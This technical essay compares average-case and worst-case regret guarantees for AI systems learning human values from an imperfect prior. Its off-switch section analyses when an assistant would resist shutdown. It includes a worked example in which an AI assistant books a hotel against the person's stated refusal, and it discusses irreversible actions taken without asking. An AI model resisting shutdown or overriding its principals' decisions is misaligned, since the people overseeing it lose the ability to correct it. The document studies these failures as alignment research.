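# Average-case and worst-case guarantees for learning human values when the prior is wrong

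## What is being promised: average and worst-case regret

In value learning, an AI system acts for people without a full description of what they want and infers the rest from their behaviour. The system, or agent, might watch someone do a chore, record which of two answers a reader picks, or notice that a cook has pushed its arm away from the stove. Many designs are Bayesian: the agent starts with a probability for each thing people might value and revises those probabilities as feedback comes in. For some of these designs, theorists have proved that the agent will, on average, lose little compared with an agent that knew people's values from the outset. The average uses the starting probabilities as weights. Researchers disagree about how useful such a proof is when those probabilities are wrong, and about whether designers should require a stronger guarantee.

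*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a common formal setting, a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff. A reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the human values them, determines that payoff. The human knows the reward function. The robot starts with only a prior, which gives a probability to each candidate reward function before the robot has seen any feedback. Each candidate is called a value hypothesis and is usually written θ. As the human acts, the robot updates its prior by Bayes' rule to get a posterior. The paper proves that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's posterior, so the robot can forget the rest of the history.

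In their smallest example, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ, a number from 0 to 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot's prior treats all values of θ as equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples, and the robot assumes that people do this only when θ is below one third. Its posterior is then uniform between 0 and one third, and it does best by acting as if θ were the mean, one sixth. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

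The step from "two staples" to "θ below one third" rests on a human model, the assumed link between what people value and the feedback they give. In Bayes' rule the human model supplies the likelihood. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people choose better options more often:

P(person chooses c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum over all options c′

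Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably people pick what is best by their own standards. When two options differ by one unit of reward, a person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. The options are explicit when a robot shows somebody two routes and asks which they prefer. They are implicit when somebody demonstrates a route, since they could have taken any other, or hits the off switch, since they could have let the robot carry on. In each case the posterior is proportional to this likelihood times the prior.

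### Regret, averaged and at its worst

Regret is the value lost by not acting as well as possible under the true reward function. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, set the benchmark as the best feasible decision rule for someone who already knew the truth. Write R(θ) for the agent's expected regret when θ is the true hypothesis. It is an expectation because feedback is noisy and the agent may randomise, and in a problem with many rounds it adds up the losses of all of them. An agent therefore has a whole list of regrets, one for each hypothesis, and anyone who wants to compare two agents has to boil each list down to one figure. There are two standard ways to do it:

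Bayesian regret = Σ p(θ) R(θ), the average over hypotheses with the prior's weights p(θ)

Worst-case regret = max R(θ), the largest value over all hypotheses in a stated class

Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, connect average and worst-case regret with two ways of posing the problem. In the first, the prior is fixed and the goal is to find the strategy with the lowest Bayesian regret. This is a well-defined optimisation, so they call it "merely a computational problem". In the second, which they trace to Robbins (1952), the goal is to find a strategy whose regret R(θ) is low for every θ.

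Lim and Park define both average-case and worst-case regret as a decision rule's highest Bayesian regret over a set of priors. This is ordinary Bayesian regret when the set has a single member, and worst-case regret when the set contains every possible prior, because one of those priors puts all its weight on the worst hypothesis. Robust Bayes, the practice of working with a set of priors, covers the sets between these two extremes.

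A worst-case bound is stronger than an average-case bound. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so a bound on worst-case regret also bounds Bayesian regret under every prior over the same hypotheses. A bound on Bayesian regret under one prior gives only a weaker bound under another. The definition of Bayesian regret is also awkward when the agent is Bayesian, because the agent chooses actions using the same prior that the analyst uses to weight the results. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, note that Bayesian regret essentially assumes a correct prior. For example, an agent that is certain of one hypothesis has zero Bayesian regret under its own prior, even if that hypothesis is false. The analysis of Bayesian regret in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) likewise requires access to the true prior.

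Much of the theory about wrong priors concerns Thompson sampling, an algorithm that dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, updates the posterior on what it observes, and repeats. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions that either succeed or fail. The agent has tried action 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, action 2 a thousand times with 400, and action 3 five times with 2. An agent that always takes the action with the best estimate would probably stay with action 1 forever. Thompson sampling chooses action 1 with probability 0.82, action 3 with probability 0.18, and action 2 almost never. These are also the posterior probabilities that each action is the best one, so the algorithm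 explores where it might still learn something useful.

### An invented example

The example below is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A household asks an AI agent to free up space on a shared drive. The agent finds an old folder and can either delete it at once ("act now") or ask the household and wait a day for the reply ("ask first"). Under hypothesis A, the household cares about space and dislikes interruptions. Under B, it is mildly fond of some of the files. Under C, the folder holds the only recordings of a relative who has died.

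| Value hypothesis | Prior probability | Regret of "act now" | Regret of "ask first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wants the space | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| B: mildly fond of some files | 0.099 | 2 | 0 |
| C: irreplaceable recordings | 0.001 | 500 | 0 |
| Average (Bayesian regret) | | 0.698 | 0.9 |
| Worst case | | 500 | 1 |

Deleting the folder now has a Bayesian regret of 0.099 × 2 + 0.001 × 500 = 0.698, and asking first has 0.90 × 1 = 0.9, so an agent that minimises average regret deletes it. An agent that chooses between the two actions by their worst-case regret asks, because the worst case is 1 for asking and 500 for deleting. Thompson sampling would draw A nine times in ten and delete the folder, which gives it a Bayesian regret of about 0.718 and an expected regret of 450 if C is true.

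Hypothesis C has a probability of only 0.1% but contributes 0.5 of the 0.698. If its probability rose to about 0.14%, and A's fell by the same amount, the two averages would be equal at roughly 0.9. At any higher probability, the averaging agent would also ask. The decision therefore depends on a difference of about 0.04 percentage points, and few designers could justify choosing 0.1% over 0.14% or the reverse.

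### Whose uncertainty the prior describes

Whether 0.1% is "wrong" depends on what the number is supposed to describe, and researchers use the same symbol for at least three things.

On one reading, the prior is the agent's credence about a single fixed truth. There is one household, and 0.1% is the agent's degree of belief in C. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes regret this way, as the loss an agent subjectively expects under its own prior. The household either loses 500 or doesn't, so nothing averages out, and there are no frequencies for the prior to match. The prior can still be wrong if it doesn't fit the evidence the agent had, or if it gives too little weight to what turns out to be true. Liu and Li use the second sense and measure a prior's quality by the probability it assigns to the true model.

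A prior can also describe the spread of values in a population. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) models a chatbot whose users arrive one after another, each with hidden preferences drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution. The system starts with no preference data and builds its prior from earlier users' sessions. In tests with students simulated by a language model, it removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable regret that comes from showing answers in randomly chosen styles. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) explains that a system must rely entirely on its prior for a new user, who has given no feedback. It estimates the prior from population data where such data exist and otherwise uses an uninformed one.

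On the population reading, the example's weights become numbers of households. Among a million households, 99,000 hold B and 1,000 hold C. Deleting every folder produces a total regret of 99,000 × 2 + 1,000 × 500 = 698,000 units, compared with 900,000 for asking everybody. Deleting has the lower total, but the 1,000 households that hold C bear 500,000 units of it. The prior is wrong if its weights do not match the frequencies in the population, which a survey could in principle show. If about 1,400 households had irreplaceable recordings, rather than the 1,000 the designer assumed, asking would become the better choice. The survey has to reach the right people, though. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) warns that the raters who supply training data may not represent the users whom the system will serve, and that fitting one reward function to all raters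 amounts to assuming a single user with the average preference. In the example, that would leave the households with recordings out of the model altogether.

To lay the groundwork for defining catastrophe, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, instead interpret the prior as the designer's uncertainty. They reason that a prior installed in the agent is part of the agent, so it makes little sense to evaluate the agent by it. They assume that the designer could, given enough time, write down their own preferences as a computer program. Before starting, the designer does not know which program would result, and Marklund and colleagues call this specification uncertainty. In their model, all uncertainty about the reward function is of this kind, whereas uncertainty about how the world works can also come from missing facts.

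Under the designer's reading, a wrong prior means that the designer has misjudged their own preferences. The designer puts 0.1% on C but would have put 5% on it after a week of going through the drive. This reading depends heavily on the assumption that, with enough time, the designer could work out what they prefer. If a person's preferences have no definite form, it is hard to say what a correct distribution over specifications would be. The agent's built-in prior may also differ from the designer's, in which case average regret can be low under the agent's prior and high under the designer's.

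These readings need different measures of error. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) measures the total variation distance between the prior the agent uses and the true prior from which its tasks come. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The measure suits a population. With one fixed truth, the only candidate for a "true prior" is the distribution that puts all its weight on the true hypothesis. The example's prior is then off by 0.1 if A is true and by 0.999 if C is true. But C being true wouldn't by itself prove that the prior was a bad forecast, because an event with a probability of one in a thousand can still happen.

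### Wrong weights, a missing truth and a wrong human model

A misspecified prior gives the wrong weights, or gives the truth no weight at all. Simchowitz and colleagues regard some error in the weights as unavoidable, since any prior a designer chooses is at best an approximation. As long as the truth has some positive probability (a "grain of truth"), a Bayesian agent with enough time should still converge on the best policy. Simchowitz and colleagues focus on cases where time is short. A news site, for example, has only a few chances to recommend an article before a new visitor leaves, which is little time to correct a bad prior. The household in the example has even less time, because deletion happens once.

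Leaving the truth out of the prior is a different failure. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood, so a hypothesis that the designer omitted stays at zero however much feedback arrives. Suppose the designer never thought of C and gave its thousandth of the probability to A. Acting now would then have an average regret of 0.198, against 0.901 for asking, and would look clearly better. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who keeps pushing a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. None of the robot's hypotheses includes distance to the table. A standard Bayesian learner treats each push as evidence about which of its hypotheses is right, without checking whether any of them is right. Keeping a full probability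 distribution does not help, because the distribution covers only the hypotheses on the list.

The human model, meaning the assumption about how people turn values into actions, can be wrong even when the prior is perfect. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) explains that many combinations of a reward function and a way of pursuing it would produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot reveal the reward. Inference therefore depends on the human model and can be brittle when that model is wrong. One common assumption is that people act nearly optimally. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, object that people are often still finding out what they like. Their example is a viewer who samples many genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. A recommender that treats the early choices as settled preferences will misjudge what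 the viewer likes, even though its data is accurate.

The same thing can happen to the household. Suppose somebody tells the agent to "clear out the old stuff", and the agent's human model gives this message a probability of 0.9 under A, 0.3 under B and 0.01 under C, on the assumption that people remember what is in their folders. The update cuts the probability of C from one in a thousand to about one in 84,000, and the average regret of acting now falls below 0.08. But if the household has forgotten what the folder holds, it is equally likely to send the message under all three hypotheses, so the message carries no information and the probability of C should stay at one in a thousand.

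## The case for averaging over the best prior available

In the folder example, any choice of action favours some kinds of household over others. People who favour averaging want designers to make this trade-off openly, using probabilities. They think a designer should gather the available evidence about what people value, turn it into a prior, and build the agent that does best on average under that prior. If someone shows that the prior is poor, the designer should replace it with a better one and average again.

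Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, give a practical reason for averaging over a prior. They separate hard knowledge, which fixes the list of possible hypotheses, from soft knowledge, which makes some of them more likely than others. Most regret bounds at the time depended only on hard knowledge. A designer with years of records about what users want cannot use such a bound to work out how much those records help, or how much better the agent should do as it learns more.

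### Coherence and undominated rules

The older philosophical arguments for averaging appeal to coherence. Somebody whose betting odds break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Somebody who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original flavor. In the essay *Complete Class* (2018), Abram Demski objects to both arguments on the grounds that a belief is not the same thing as a willingness to bet, and that losing money in a hypothetical game is a weak reason to change how one makes real decisions. Demski prefers the complete class theorem, which concerns the decision the agent actually faces.

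The theorem compares decision rules by their expected loss under each hypothesis. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it, and it is a Bayes rule if it has the lowest average loss under some prior. Duanmu and Roy (2016) set out the basic result in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. If the number of hypotheses and the losses are finite, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule, and every Bayes rule whose prior gives each hypothesis some weight is admissible.

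Demski's example has two possible worlds. Action 1 yields 2 in both, action 2 yields 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and action 3 yields 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither action 2 nor action 3 dominates action 1, but choosing between them with a fair coin does, because its expected value is 5.5 in each world. Action 1 is also not the best choice under any prior. If p is the probability of the first world, action 2 has an expected value of 10 − 9p and action 3 has an expected value of 1 + 9p, and the larger of these is never below 5.5.

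The general proof is geometric. It represents each rule as a point whose coordinates are the rule's losses under each hypothesis. Because agents can randomise between rules, the achievable points form a convex set. If a rule is admissible, this set does not overlap with the region of points that would dominate the rule, so a flat surface can separate the two. The vector perpendicular to that surface has one component for each hypothesis, and scaling those components to sum to one gives a prior under which the rule is optimal.

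In the folder example, the theorem rules out some foolish behaviour, such as interrupting the household and then deleting the folder whatever the answer. That policy has regrets of 1, 2 and 500 under A, B and C. Asking and heeding the reply dominates it, with regrets of 1, 0 and 0. But the theorem cannot settle whether to delete at once or ask first. Deleting at once is the Bayes rule when the probability of A is greater than twice that of B plus 500 times that of C, and asking is the Bayes rule when it is smaller. Both are admissible, and so is every random mixture of the two.

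So the theorem shows that each undominated rule is a Bayes rule for some prior, but gives no reason to think that this prior is right. Even a rule chosen for its worst-case regret is often a Bayes rule for a pessimistic, "least favourable" prior. Demski accepts that the argument only supports having "some" prior, and suggests that realistic agents have further reasons to spread their probabilities widely. An admissible rule can also do much worse than an inadmissible one. An agent that needlessly asked the household twice might have a regret of 2 under A and 0 otherwise. Asking once dominates asking twice, so asking twice is inadmissible, yet if C is true, asking twice beats the admissible rule of deleting at once by 500.

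The link between admissible rules and priors is also weaker when there are infinitely many hypotheses, as there are when a reward function has adjustable weights. Duanmu and Roy explain that admissible rules then need not be Bayes rules. Under some regularity conditions they are limits of Bayes rules, and under stricter ones they minimise average loss for an "improper" prior, whose total weight is infinite. A limit of Bayes rules can also be inadmissible, as Charles Stein showed for estimating several averages at once.

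Theorists have repaired the link in two ways. Duanmu and Roy prove that if the hypotheses form a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 in the paperclip game, and losses vary continuously across it, then a rule is Bayes exactly when no other rule beats it by a fixed margin under every hypothesis. In *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019) show that all admissible rules are Bayes rules, assuming only that losses have a lower limit. Their result relies on allowing priors whose probabilities add up across finitely many events but perhaps not across infinitely many. Someone who defends averaging can therefore keep the theorem in most settings if they accept some strange priors.

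### How much a Bayesian agent loses on average

The complete class theorem does not limit how much a Bayesian agent will lose, but regret bounds do so for particular algorithms. In the standard problem, an agent picks one of K actions in each of T rounds. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 and does not see what the other actions would have earned. Bubeck and Liu prove that, under every prior, Thompson sampling has a Bayesian regret of at most 14√(KT). No bound that holds under every prior can have a smaller order than √(KT), because under some priors every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20.

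The average regret per round is then at most 14√(K/T), which falls slowly towards zero as T grows. An agent cannot lose more than T in T rounds, so the bound is informative only once T exceeds 196K, or 1,960 rounds for ten actions. It therefore gives no useful guarantee for a one-time decision, such as a household's agent deleting a folder.

Specific prior knowledge can give a much better guarantee. Bubeck and Liu also study a choice between two actions in which the agent knows the better action's average reward and the gap Δ between the two averages, but not which action is better. A version of Thompson sampling that starts by giving each action an equal chance of being the better one has a regret of at most Δ + 578/Δ, however many rounds it plays and whichever action is better.

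Russo and Van Roy's bound takes account of how much the agent already knows. They prove that the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling is at most √(KTH/2), where H is the entropy of the best action:

H = −Σ P(a is best) · ln P(a is best), with the sum over all actions a

Entropy measures the agent's uncertainty about which action is best. It is ln K when all K actions are equally likely to be best, and 0 when the agent is certain. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound works out as follows.

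| Agent's prior about the best action | H | Bound on Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|
| All ten equally likely | 2.30 | 339 |
| One has 99%, the others share 1% | 0.078 | 62 |
| One has 100% | 0 | 0 |

Bubeck and Liu's bound for the same problem is about 4,430. It grows more slowly with K, but its constant is so large that Russo and Van Roy's bound is smaller for any realistic number of actions.

The proof rests on what Russo and Van Roy call the information ratio:

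Γ = (expected regret in a round)² / (information the agent expects to gain in that round about which action is best)

The information gained is the expected fall in entropy. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the ratio as roughly the loss per bit of information. If the ratio is small, the agent risks a large loss only in rounds where it expects to learn a lot.

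The first step is to show that Γ is at most K/2. Thompson sampling plays each action with the probability that it is the best one, so Russo and Van Roy can write the expected regret in a round as an average of gaps over actions. An action's gap is the reward the agent would expect from it if told that it was the best, minus the reward the agent expects from it now. A large gap means that the action's reward is good evidence about whether it is the best. Pinsker's inequality quantifies this. If the means of two distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 differ by g, the KL divergence between them, a measure of how much they differ, is at least 2g². Summing over the K actions introduces a factor of K, so the squared regret is at most K/2 times the information gained.

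Rearranging the ratio gives an expected regret of at most √(K/2 × information gained) in each round. The agent starts with entropy H, which cannot fall below zero, so the expected information gained over all rounds is at most H. The bound on total regret is largest when the agent gains H/T in each of the T rounds. The expected regret is then at most √(KH/2T) per round and √(KTH/2) in total.

A confident prior gives a smaller bound because the agent has less to learn and so fewer reasons to experiment. If an action's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, d replaces K in the bound, because what the agent learns about one action carries over to others. For a robot with 1,000 possible movements that differ in five features, the bound would be about 14 times smaller. If every round reveals what all the actions would have earned, the bound is √(TH/2), which does not depend on K.

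### Whose average it is

All of these averages use the agent's own prior, except in the two-action result, which holds whichever action is better. Both general proofs assume that the truth is drawn from that prior. Under this assumption, the hypothesis that Thompson sampling draws has the same distribution as the true hypothesis, given everything the agent has seen, but this no longer holds when the prior is wrong. Bubeck and Liu use this match between distributions in the first step of their proof, and Russo and Van Roy use it to rewrite the regret as a set of gaps.

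The last row of the table shows the extreme case, an agent that is certain and so has zero Bayesian regret even when it is wrong. If another action is better by 0.4 a round, the agent loses 4,000 over 10,000 rounds and never finds out. The 99% prior has a milder version of the same problem, and Liu and Li's bounds describe how bad it can get. A designer could therefore make the guarantee look better by making the agent more confident, without learning anything about what people want.

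Some priors do limit the agent's regret whatever the truth is. Russo and Van Roy mention a result by Agrawal and Goyal for rewards that are either 0 or 1 and a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely, independently for each action. With this prior, the regret of Thompson sampling is of order √(KT ln T) for every possible truth. But the prior contains no information about which action is best, so a designer who uses it gives up the benefit of soft knowledge.

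The bounds also assume that the agent sees its reward, or an outcome whose reward it can calculate. This is reasonable for a chatbot whose users rate every answer honestly, but not for an agent that must infer how well it did from ambiguous reactions such as a shrug.

### At most twice the mistakes

Regret compares an agent with someone who knows the truth, a standard no real agent could match. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) instead compares Thompson sampling with the best policy that has to learn from the same prior and the same kind of feedback. It counts mistakes, meaning rounds in which the agent does not choose the best action, and proves that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many on average as any other policy. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found the proof, which confirms a conjecture from 2014.

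A single round shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose one action is best with probability q, where q is at least one half, and a second action is best otherwise. The best policy picks the likelier action and is wrong with probability 1 − q. Thompson sampling picks the likelier action with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, so it is wrong with probability 2q(1 − q). That is 2q times the best policy's error probability, and 2q approaches 2 as the agent becomes more certain. Sellke and Valiant extend the comparison to any number of actions and rounds, and to cases where early mistakes count for more than late ones.

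This is a strong result for an advocate of averaging, because Thompson sampling is simple and the theorem guarantees that a more elaborate use of the same prior could at best halve the number of mistakes. For human values, however, two of the theorem's conditions matter a great deal. First, the actions have to be independent under the prior, so that trying one reveals nothing about another. Value hypotheses usually link many actions, so an agent that learns how much a household treasures one set of recordings has learned something about every other folder. Second, all mistakes count equally. In the folder example, deleting at once is a mistake with probability 0.1 and asking first is a mistake with probability 0.9, so deleting is nine times better by this measure, in which a loss of 2 and a loss of 500 count the same.

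### Agents without an explicit prior

Most AI systems in use do not run Thompson sampling or store a probability for each value hypothesis, but these theorems may still be relevant to them. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, claims that for any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, there is some natural prior under which its Bayesian regret vanishes in the limit. Kosoy would not call an algorithm reasonable if it lacked this property. Kosoy extends the claim to deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by trial and error, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or how fast the regret shrinks.

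If Kosoy is right, Bayesian regret can be used to compare even algorithms that look nothing like Bayesian ones. But the claim, like the complete class theorem, is that a suitable prior exists for a given algorithm. Designers of an agent that serves people would still have to identify that prior and check whether it gives sensible weight to what people value. A neural network might learn quickly in environments that its implicit prior makes likely, and slowly or never in a household like C.

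### Assistance games and the off switch

Theorists call games like the paperclip one assistance games. The assistant maximises the average under its posterior, which applies the averaging position directly to values. The best-known result about these games concerns whether the assistant would let people switch it off. A system with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it cannot pursue that goal once it is off.

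*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. A robot can take an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot has only a probability distribution over U.

Suppose the human knows U and allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. If the robot waits, the human's veto replaces every negative value of U with 0, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Acting at once is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

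In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In Russell's version, Rob thinks U, the booking's value to Alice, is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Neth adds a version in which Rob is more confident.

| Rob's belief about U | Book at once | Do nothing | Ask Alice |
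|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 |
| Between −10 and 90 | 40 | 0 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 |

In the second row, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel and still does better by asking. The advantage is only 0.5, because there is a 10% chance of a veto and a veto saves 5 on average. If Rob were certain, asking would gain him nothing, so his incentive to defer comes entirely from his uncertainty.

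Asking also carries no penalty in this game. In the folder example, the household's veto is worth 0.698 to the agent and the penalty for asking is 0.9, so the averaging agent deletes the folder. Once asking carries a penalty, whether the agent defers depends on its prior again.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider humans who make errors. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

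Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here the slope is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action increases with U, and a correction means the human overrides the robot's best guess. The robot does better by waiting when it is unsure and the human's choices track U closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and finds that, for any beliefs and any kind of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

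Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it more willing to wait but less useful. *The Off-Switch Game* simulates a robot that receives a noisy signal from each customer, where customers differ in their preferences. The robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian posterior, and the loss from excess uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The paper concludes that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. This is a good reason to put effort into the prior, but also an equally good reason to worry if that effort fails.

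Later models weaken the result in other ways. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the AI system and the human each see only part of the situation. When both play optimally, a system assisting a perfectly rational human still sometimes avoids shutdown, and limited communication between them can make it defer less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that an earlier attempt to make the game more rigorous left out how the robot learns what the human prefers.

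### Neth's objection

Neth argues that the off-switch theorem needs stronger assumptions than its supporters acknowledge, including that the robot values information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation, provided that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that AI agents will meet these conditions. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, so real agents can only approximate it. An agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly will in some situations do better to refuse free information. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that use a set of priors instead of one, can also prefer not to learn. People who favour averaging can use this last point against those alternatives.

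Neth's other argument works even against a perfect Bayesian. Suppose that with probability ε, Alice's answer misleads Rob: she says no when she wants the hotel, or yes when she doesn't. She might be lying, or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear. In the confident version of the example, asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob stops asking when ε is above about 1.2%. If Rob were more confident about the hotel, an even smaller error rate would be enough.

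Rob would still be willing to listen in this case, as Good's theorem requires, but deferring also means doing what Alice says. With ε at 2%, if Rob heard a "no" and were free to choose, it would put the chance that she really wanted the hotel at about 16%. She would gain so much if she did want it that booking would still be worth about 2.8 on average, so Rob would book it against her stated wishes.

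One reply is that Rob is right. If Alice's answers are sometimes wrong and Rob has good evidence that she would love the hotel, always obeying her would leave her worse off on average. The toddler in the car is a similar case, and *The Off-Switch Game* states that deference depends on a human who chooses effectively. Neth grants that not deferring looks acceptable when Rob's prior is reasonable. With a strange prior, however, the same reasoning could lead Rob to permanently change the world without asking. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky orange. Ryan Carey's counterexamples show that errors in the robot's model can also remove its incentive to defer.

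Another reply is that refusals to defer would be rare. Neth answers that a single one could be catastrophic, and that people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time. The second point is persuasive, since an error rate of 1.2% is low for human communication. But it doesn't show that Rob would often refuse, because the error rate above which Rob stops deferring depends on the prior. In Russell's original version, where Rob is much less sure, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and remains better than booking until ε reaches about 31%.

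The off-switch game gives the robot an uncertain objective because designers could not write down a reward function that captured what people want. If the robot always deferred to humans, designers would not have to get its beliefs right either. But if human signals can mislead, designers must get those beliefs right. Neth's most serious point is that there is no reason to expect specifying the correct prior over human preferences to be any easier than specifying the preferences.

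## The case for a bound that holds for every value function

Designers who doubt that they can specify a correct prior may prefer a guarantee that does not need one. They argue that no household draws its values from the designer's prior, so low average regret over that prior guarantees nothing for any particular household. In the folder example, deleting at once does best on average, but a household with irreplaceable recordings loses 500. A bound on worst-case regret protects that household too.

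Regan and Boutilier (2012) explain in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that if a policy (a rule for choosing actions) has a worst-case regret of δ, no other policy could have done better by more than δ, whatever the true reward function is. People who accept the same list of hypotheses can agree on δ even if they disagree about their probabilities.

The drawback is that the agent ignores good evidence about which values are common. Suppose that in a survey of a million households, only one has irreplaceable recordings, 99,000 are mildly fond of some files, and the rest want the space. Deleting every folder produces a total regret of 198,500 units, and asking everybody produces 900,999. An agent that compares the two actions by worst-case regret still asks, as it would if half the households had recordings.

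### Maximin reward and minimax regret

Maximin reward and minimax regret are two common ways to plan for the worst case. Maximin reward picks the policy whose lowest reward over all hypotheses is highest, and minimax regret picks the policy whose highest regret is lowest. The two can pick different policies. Suppose an agent is planning a family's weekend, and a hiking trip is worth 100 if the family likes hiking and 0 if it doesn't, while a weekend at home is worth 1 either way. An agent using maximin reward chooses the weekend at home, which guarantees 1. An agent using minimax regret chooses the trip, because the family loses at most 1 by going and could lose 99 by staying.

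Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage had suggested without endorsing. It penalises a policy under a reward function only if another policy does better under that same function. Maximin reward can instead depend entirely on a reward function under which the agent's choices make no difference. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* gives the extreme case, in which rewards are never negative and the class includes a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy then has a worst-case reward of zero, so maximin cannot choose between them. A low worst-case reward is therefore a poor sign of catastrophe, since the agent may have done no harm.

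Regan and Boutilier apply minimax regret to planning problems in which the agent knows how its actions change the world but knows each reward only to within a range. Their method first finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions. It then searches the allowed ranges for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret, and adds it to the list. It repeats both steps until the newest reward function causes no more regret than those already listed. The resulting policy has the lowest worst-case regret, and computing it requires no prior. Searching for the worst reward function is slow, so exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. A faster approximation was off by well under 10% on average.

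Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, set up a similar game but give the agent an expert to watch. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. The agent does not know the weights, and maximises its worst-case advantage over the expert:

v* = max over policies, min over weights w, of w · (agent's feature totals − expert's feature totals)

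Suppose the features of a driving task are speed and distance from other cars, and the expert scores 3 on each. One policy scores 6 and 2, and another scores 2 and 6. Either policy alone does worse than the expert if only its weaker feature matters. An agent that tosses a fair coin to pick one of them scores 4 on each feature on average, so it beats the expert by 1 whatever weights the features have.

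Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds such mixtures. It starts with equal weights on all the features and computes the best policy for those weights. Then it shifts weight towards the features on which this policy compares worst with the expert, and repeats. The final agent picks one of the resulting policies at random. The number of repetitions the algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's feature totals, so its agent's performance stayed close to the expert's even when the expert did badly.

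### How the minimax theorem connects the two positions

In both methods, the opponent has the advantage of moving second. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that in many games of this kind the order of play makes no difference, as long as the players can randomise. Syed and Schapire use it to show that v* is never negative. If the opponent had to fix the weights first, the agent could respond with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. By the theorem, the agent can guarantee the same margin over the expert when it moves first.

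Applied to regret, the theorem connects worst-case guarantees with averages:

min over policies of worst-case regret = max over priors of the lowest achievable Bayesian regret

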